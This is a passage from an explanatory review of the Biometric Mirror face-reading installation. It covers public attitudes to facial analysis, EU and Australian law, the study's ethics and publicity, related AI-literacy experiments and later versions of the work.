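People in all four countries tended to oppose judgements of trustworthiness and intelligence, but their average rating was about 5, which means only "rather disagree". Their reasoning differed more between countries. Negative arguments made up 58 per cent of the arguments from Japan, 55 per cent from Argentina, 51 per cent from the United States and 43 per cent from Kenya. These shares are approximate because software sorted most of the 35,579 written answers and made a fair number of mistakes.

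Neither study showed participants a photograph or a rating of themselves, so their dislike of character judgements can't be a reaction to an unflattering rating. This makes it more likely that the Melbourne interviewees were expressing a view that many people share, although neither study included Australians.

Australian surveys have mostly asked about facial recognition or about AI in general. According to Biometric Update's *Australians support facial recognition for govt use but not in shops*, researchers at Monash University and the Australian National University found that 43.5 per cent supported facial recognition overall and 30.8 per cent opposed it. Almost three quarters said they knew little about it. Respondents preferred government use to commercial use, as did interviewees in Melbourne.

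The share of Australians who consider facial recognition one of the biggest privacy risks has since risen, from 27 per cent in 2023 to 45 per cent in 2026, the OAIC reports. In the same survey of 1,504 adults, 64 per cent accepted AI for detecting fraud but only 25 per cent accepted it for automated decisions about eligibility or risk, according to the OAIC's *ACAPS 2026 Infographics* (2026). Almost all wanted conditions in place before organisations used AI in decisions that might affect them. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that 79 per cent expect to be told when AI systems use their personal information, up from 71 per cent in 2023.

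Support for government use also has limits. In New South Wales, 70 per cent of respondents to a 2026 survey were concerned about the state government's use of AI and automated decisions, according to Digital Watch's *NSW privacy survey highlights concern over AI and data breaches*. People may be content for the state to use software to identify a suspect but not to decide who gets a benefit, which was roughly P39's position. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, a review of 251 studies by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), also reports that attitudes depend heavily on the setting, with more support where AI assists human skill than where it seems to replace judgement or threaten civil liberties.

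P11 raised the idea of reviewing and amending one's data, but in a survey reported by IT Brief Australia, only 11 per cent said they could easily see their data and ask for corrections or deletion. Of those who had a privacy concern but kept quiet, 56 per cent thought that raising it would make no difference.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses some of these objections. According to Ullstein and colleagues' summary of the April 2024 text, the Act bans software that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. It also bans using biometric data to sort people by race, politics, religion or other convictions, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for some police work. A company that installed Biometric Mirror in a European office would probably break both rules, because the readout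 included emotion and race. Neither ban mentions aggressiveness or trustworthiness, although people in the surveys objected more to judgements of trustworthiness than to readings of emotional expressions. Software that rated applicants on such traits could still fall under other parts of the Act.

The leading Australian case concerns facial recognition. According to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the Administrative Review Tribunal held on 4 February 2026 that Bunnings did not need customers' consent to scan their faces, since it could show that violence, threats and serious theft were a recurring problem in its shops. This reversed part of a 2024 ruling by the privacy commissioner. But the tribunal agreed that Bunnings had failed to give proper notice and said it should have carried out a formal risk assessment, according to the OAIC. The commissioner did not appeal, and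 advised retailers in the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision* to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". A similar case against the retailer Kmart is still under review, with hearings due in early 2027.

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would introduce facial recognition in most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers’ faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the system will compare everyone who enters with a watchlist and delete the data within two seconds if there is no match. Most shoppers will therefore have no data to review or amend, and anyone who objects will have to shop elsewhere, much as P11 described in 2018. But the tribunal's reasoning depended on the violence and theft in Bunnings' stores, and a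 shop that wanted to guess its customers' temperament to sell them things would struggle to make the same case.

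## Provoking people in order to inform them

When a store's software analyzes shoppers' faces, the shoppers rarely find out the results. Biometric Mirror showed people their results, because the researchers believed that people understand a technology's consequences better when it assesses them personally.

The idea draws on design fiction and on adversarial design, which Carl DiSalvo described in a 2012 book of that name. Adversarial designers make objects that provoke disagreement and challenge an industry's normal practices. Biometric Mirror used its closing message as the fiction and its readout as the provocation. Wouters and colleagues also point to *Quantified Self*, a theatre performance about personal data that helped spectators see why they should know what companies do with their data. The researchers wanted a similar effect from something that looked like an ordinary product.

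It is hard to be both provocative and open. At the launch, Wouters and Vetere recommended interfaces that are "open about the assumptions made by AI". But Wouters told Digital Trends that the system was initially "quite secretive about what to expect", and that its opening question "is what lures people in". A fuller warning would have been fairer to visitors but spoiled some of the surprise.

### Protecting visitors

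The researchers could only show that software misjudges people by letting it do so. They knew from earlier studies that being misjudged can hurt someone's mood and social standing, and that their own software was often wrong. They also worried that the public would think they endorsed the prejudices it reproduced.

The university's Human Research Ethics Committee approved the study. Visitors were repeatedly asked for consent and given two easy ways to stop and counselling contacts. The scenarios they saw began with "imagine". The team also changed the database's "emotional instability" to "emotional stability", but the closing message that Computerworld printed still described its reader as emotionally unstable.

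To prepare for publicity, the researchers also wrote about the project's purpose for two media outlets, which could help a visitor make sense of an insulting readout. The university had holding statements (prepared replies to likely criticism) that mainly protected the university, but it never had to use them.

Before the launch, the team ran a two-week pilot in a laboratory, open only to research staff. A printed statement stood beside the screen, and no researcher was present. Two of the staff raised concerns about the ethics of the study. After talking to them, the team attributed their concerns to the lack of a public source of information about the study's purpose, procedure and data. The public version had a project page.

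Wouters and colleagues do not quote the two people who objected, so readers can't tell whether these people were unaware of the study's purpose or understood it and still thought it wrong to tell strangers they are weird. A web page explaining the purpose can satisfy only someone who was unaware of it. The paper also doesn't say how many staff tried the device, so two objections could be a small share or a large one.

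Research staff were convenient testers, but they were not the people most likely to suffer from profiling. In *Face Mis-ID*, Raz, Bintz and Guet built a demonstration of how facial recognition errors vary with race and gender, and piloted it with three panels of community organisers who worked on immigration, racial justice and the concerns of former prisoners. A similar pilot in Melbourne might have reached some of the people the finished screen probably put off.

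No visitor complained through any of the advertised channels, which Wouters and colleagues call one of their most salient observations. But to complain, a visitor had to notice the contact details and then write to the team responsible for the insulting readout, whereas staff in the pilot could speak to a colleague. The researchers admit that they could not be at the screen all the time or follow up with each participant, and that they may not have fully understood the risk to vulnerable people. They ask what happens if someone struggles with a readout later, or comes under pressure from friends who saw it. The lack of complaints makes a public outcry unlikely, but it is weak evidence that no one was privately distressed.

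Wouters and colleagues also argue that the risk of harm was no greater than with systems already in use. This is a poor defence, because they built the device to criticise those systems. The harms also differ, since someone can lose a job over a hidden score without knowing it, while a displayed score can embarrass them in front of their friends.

A label presumably hurts more if the person believes it. The paper reports that most interviewees put little faith in the psychological labels. But in *The man inside the mirror*, an article on the website of the chemical company BASF, Wouters says that people "almost blindly believe what the computer told them was true". He gives no figures, and he may have had other visitors in mind, since the interview dates from the exhibition that followed the campus study.

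A small experiment suggests that people can notice an algorithm's faults and still partly believe it. In *Dice in the Black Box* (2018), 12 people wrote while an "E-meter" displayed random readings that were presented as their mood. Their median rating of the meter was "slightly accurate", even though many had deliberately tested it. If visitors to Biometric Mirror were similar, some could have laughed at a label and still taken it seriously. A bad label is most likely to hurt the people who most need to learn that such labels are unreliable.

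### Laughter and photographs

Visitors mostly laughed at their own readouts and their friends', though the researchers had feared disgust or distress. They often photographed the readouts to share and compare. P16 called it "definitely fun", especially for groups of friends. Four interviewees described it as a "social experiment", and P31 compared it to "a computer gone rogue" that was insulting people because it was having a bad day.

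Wouters and colleagues say that this playfulness did not prevent people from thinking about the consequences. P07, for example, called the device a social experiment but also objected to anyone keeping a readout for ever. However, P07 was answering a researcher who had asked about ethics. Nobody asked most of the other visitors anything, and some of them may have laughed, taken a picture and left without thinking about the consequences.

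Laughter is also hard to interpret. A visitor who laughs because a label is obviously wrong has understood something about the software, but one who has just been labelled unattractive may laugh because friends are watching. P31 jokingly blamed the computer's temper for insults that came from strangers' ratings of photographs. The joke shows that a person can enjoy and mock the device without learning how it works.

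The photographs were another problem, because the system could delete its own record of a session but not the copies on other people's phones.

### What the publicity achieved

During the 50 days on campus, the team counted 155 online news articles in 20 countries and 2,588 social media messages that responded to the study or used its hashtag. A media metrics company estimated that the articles reached almost 204 million readers.

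Wouters and colleagues do not explain how the company calculated this figure. Reach figures usually add up the audiences of the outlets that carried a story, so someone who visits three news sites may be counted three times. The average here is about 1.3 million readers per article, which is plausible for the audience of a large news site but not for the number of people who opened a story about a screen in a Melbourne library. The figure also doesn't measure how many people understood the story or changed their minds. The messages are better evidence of a response because someone had to write each one, but there was only about one for every 79,000 claimed readers.

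Later publicity overstated the significance of Biometric Mirror's reach. In 2020, the University of Melbourne's *Biometric Mirror's new technology temple in the Netherlands* described an estimated reach of 300 million people as an "opportunity to experience an interactive AI demonstrator". Reading about the device is different from having it rate your face, and the campus screen logged 798 sessions.

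Wouters and colleagues say that most outlets explained the project's ethical purpose, but that some overseas ones reported only that the team had developed an algorithm to read personality from a photograph. The University of Melbourne's own press release may have contributed to this, because it began by announcing a system "to detect and display people's personality traits and physical attractiveness". An editor who used only that sentence would have published much the same story as the outlets the researchers criticise.

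Four companies then got in touch about using the technology or collaborating. One was an overseas supplier of facial recognition that wanted to include Biometric Mirror in its products, and the other three were recruitment companies, two of them local. One of the local recruiters told the researchers by email that it was interested in adding the algorithm to its hiring process. The team did not pursue any of these inquiries because the algorithm was unreliable.

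Wouters and colleagues suggest that the incomplete press reports explain some of the confusion. They also note that some video recruitment services already used software to assess applicants' personalities, so the recruiters may have seen Biometric Mirror as another such product. Four enquiries are too few to draw conclusions about the industry, but they make the closing messages look less far-fetched, since some visitors were asked to imagine recruiters using their readouts.

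### Awareness and AI literacy

Wouters and colleagues offer four pointers for designers of future demonstrators. Designers should give people a personal view of the problem, for example through a story or an imagined future. They should put the device in a public place where it can start a debate, after assessing how it might harm people there. They should make it provocative, but balance this against people's well-being and understanding of the technology. They should also explain its purpose and make it easy to contact the researchers.

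The paper presents this as a way to raise public awareness. It does not use the term AI literacy, which usually means being able to understand, use and question AI. A visitor could leave the library knowing that an employer might rate their face, but not that the rating came from strangers' opinions. This apparently happened to P03, who trusted the computer's judgement. The explanation was on the project page rather than the campus screen, so of the paper's four pointers for designers, the one about providing information matters most for literacy. None of the four recommends checking what people have learned.

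When the museum MOD. showed Biometric Mirror, its exhibition text began with the people who had judged the photographs and included the question, "Why believe this artificial intelligence when it says you're calm?" Mentioning these people first spoils some of the surprise, but it gives visitors the fact they need in order to question their readout.

### Do such devices teach?

Later experiments have tested parts of the idea. In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) examined how best to show the public that an image generator is biased. They had Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, produce many pictures for each of 40 descriptions, such as "a doctor" or "a felon", and blended each set into one typical portrait. Software classified only six of the 40 portraits as female. The researchers then showed 291 Americans either the portraits or a plain table of the same findings.

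Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups. The average fall was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which researchers usually consider a medium-sized effect. People spent an average of 56 seconds on the portraits and 83 on the table, so the portraits worked faster but did not change attitudes measurably more. On one question, though, Republicans who saw the portraits expressed more concern about the patterns than Republicans who saw the table. Ding and colleagues measured everything immediately afterwards, so they do not know whether the effects last.

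This challenges the case for expensive provocations, because a table is cheap and doesn't insult anyone. But the portraits did not depict the participants, so the experiment only compared a vivid display with a dull one. Biometric Mirror relied on showing people a judgement of themselves, which might have a stronger effect.

In *Atlas of AI Risks*, Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2024) tested an interactive guide to 138 uses of facial recognition. Half of their 140 American participants used the guide and half used a simpler dashboard. Among guide users, 53 per cent agreed that the tool helped them understand both risks and benefits, compared with 32 per cent of dashboard users. This gap is unsurprising, because the researchers had designed only the guide to be balanced. Participants also wrote to policymakers about facial recognition before and after using the tools. The published results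 cover usability, appearance and what people said about the tools, but do not compare the two letters, so they do not show whether the guide changed people's opinions.

The closest test of a personal judgement used smartphone data instead of faces. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) asked 465 Americans to install an app that sent some of their contacts, calendar entries, photographs and location data to AI models. The app then showed each person five guesses about subjects such as their health, money and religion. Participants rated almost half of the guesses completely accurate. Afterwards they were less comfortable giving a social media company access to each of the four kinds of data, especially photographs.

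Comfort with sharing fell most among people who found the guesses both accurate and uncomfortable. Yet people were comfortable with 66 per cent of the accurate guesses and only 27 per cent of the extremely inaccurate ones. If the same applies to faces, a device that is often wrong may cause a lot of discomfort but relatively little caution, because people who dismiss the label as wrong can dismiss the danger too.

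Radway and colleagues had no comparison group, and they acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern to please the researchers. They also measured willingness to share data, which can fall without people understanding AI any better. Still, their study shows that researchers can ask people the same questions before and after they receive a personal judgement, which the Melbourne team did not do.

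Greater awareness can also have drawbacks. For *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants wrote 132 stories about characters who saw an AI estimate of the privacy risk in a post. The character's view of the risk changed in 98 of the stories, but this often made the character anxious, and some characters began to censor themselves. Only six stories described relief, which came from feeling able to deal with the risk. Biometric Mirror told people how to delete their session data, but it could not give them control over the other cameras they passed.

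No published study appears to have measured opinions before and after a face-reading exhibit. *Quantum at a Music Festival* (2025) found that an exhibit about quantum technology had only a very small effect on visitors' attitudes. The researchers suggest this was because visitors had few beliefs for it to challenge and it wasn't very interactive. Biometric Mirror was more personal, so it might have a larger effect.

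Similar artworks have not filled the gap. SHERPA, a European project on AI ethics, reported more than 700,000 views of Tijmen Schep's online documentary *How Normal Am I?*, which also analyses the viewer's face, but views measure popularity rather than learning. Shen (2026), in *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop*, describes an installation that orders people to smile and then assesses whether they have smiled enough. It displays the word "Happy" beside the software's confidence that a person is present, a clever way to show how a measurement can acquire a false meaning. But Shen reports no audience responses, so it is unknown whether visitors notice the trick.

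### Later versions

After the campus study, Biometric Mirror became better known as an art installation. *Machine Learning Processes as Sources of Ambiguity* (2024) includes it among nine examples of AI art. The artist Lucy McRae made a separate version for Science Gallery Melbourne's 2018 exhibition *PERFECTION*. Science Gallery Melbourne's *This Magic Mirror Measures Your Personality Traits, Emotional Stability and Attractiveness* describes this version as a "sci-fi beauty salon" that also showed visitors a mathematically "perfect" version of their own face. According to BASF, the formula for perfection came from a Hollywood plastic surgeon.

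Accounts of the project often merge the exhibition and the campus study. Science Gallery's *New insights on AI and amazing public and media engagement* credits "the 50 days of the exhibition" with more than 150 articles and almost 204 million readers, but Wouters and colleagues collected those figures during the campus study. Findings from one audience may also not apply to the other, because people who enter a beauty salon in an art exhibition expect something strange, while those in the library came across what looked like a commercial product.

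In August 2020 a new version opened at Nxt Museum in Amsterdam. Visitors sat or stood at padded "shrines" and controlled the experience with their phones and head movements, while a central "altar" displayed them to others. Afterwards they received an email with their full psychometric readout and a "perfect" version of their face. The University of Melbourne described the emails as a permanent reminder of social and technical change. But the emails also abandoned the anonymity of the campus version, one of its better features, because they linked a list of supposed character flaws to a person's email address.

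The following year, Wouters and the games researcher Melissa Rogerson turned the idea into a game, Biometric DnD. It used an uploaded photograph to create a character for *Dungeons and Dragons*, a role-playing game in which players normally roll dice to determine qualities such as strength and wisdom. In *What if Melbourne was a giant Dungeons and Dragons game?*, Rogerson and Wouters (2021) report that it generated more than 25,000 characters in under a week. More than a quarter had the traits of a "Chaotic Evil Barbarian", which the software tended to assign to younger people with beards. It also associated glasses with intelligence, which is puzzling if the team used the same photographs as before, since that collection excluded faces with glasses.

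A game makes the insult easier to take, since an evil barbarian can be fun to play, but it may also make the software seem harmless. Rogerson and Wouters therefore ask readers to imagine the same analysis raising their insurance premium or making them lose a rented home. They call the data anonymous but mention looking at the photographs, and a photograph of someone's face is hard to regard as anonymous. *The Potential for Facial Biometrics in Role-Playing Games* (Wouters, Rogerson and Hu, 2021) outlines a planned study of how players experience being assessed and constrained by such a tool, but reports no findings.

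Wouters has continued to write about these issues for a general audience. His articles, collected on the *Dr Niels Wouters* page of the university's magazine, Pursuit, cover TikTok's collection of face and voice data, surveillance technology after the COVID-19 pandemic, and whether people should work with AI or turn it off. He does not oppose AI in general. He told BASF that it was "inherently a really interesting and positive innovation" but needed governance, and that companies too often sold it as a magical solution. When the project launched, Wouters and Vetere disclosed that they both received funding from Microsoft Research. They had used Microsoft software to build the device. The funding doesn't seem to have softened their criticism of facial analysis, although they criticized the technology in general rather than Microsoft's products.
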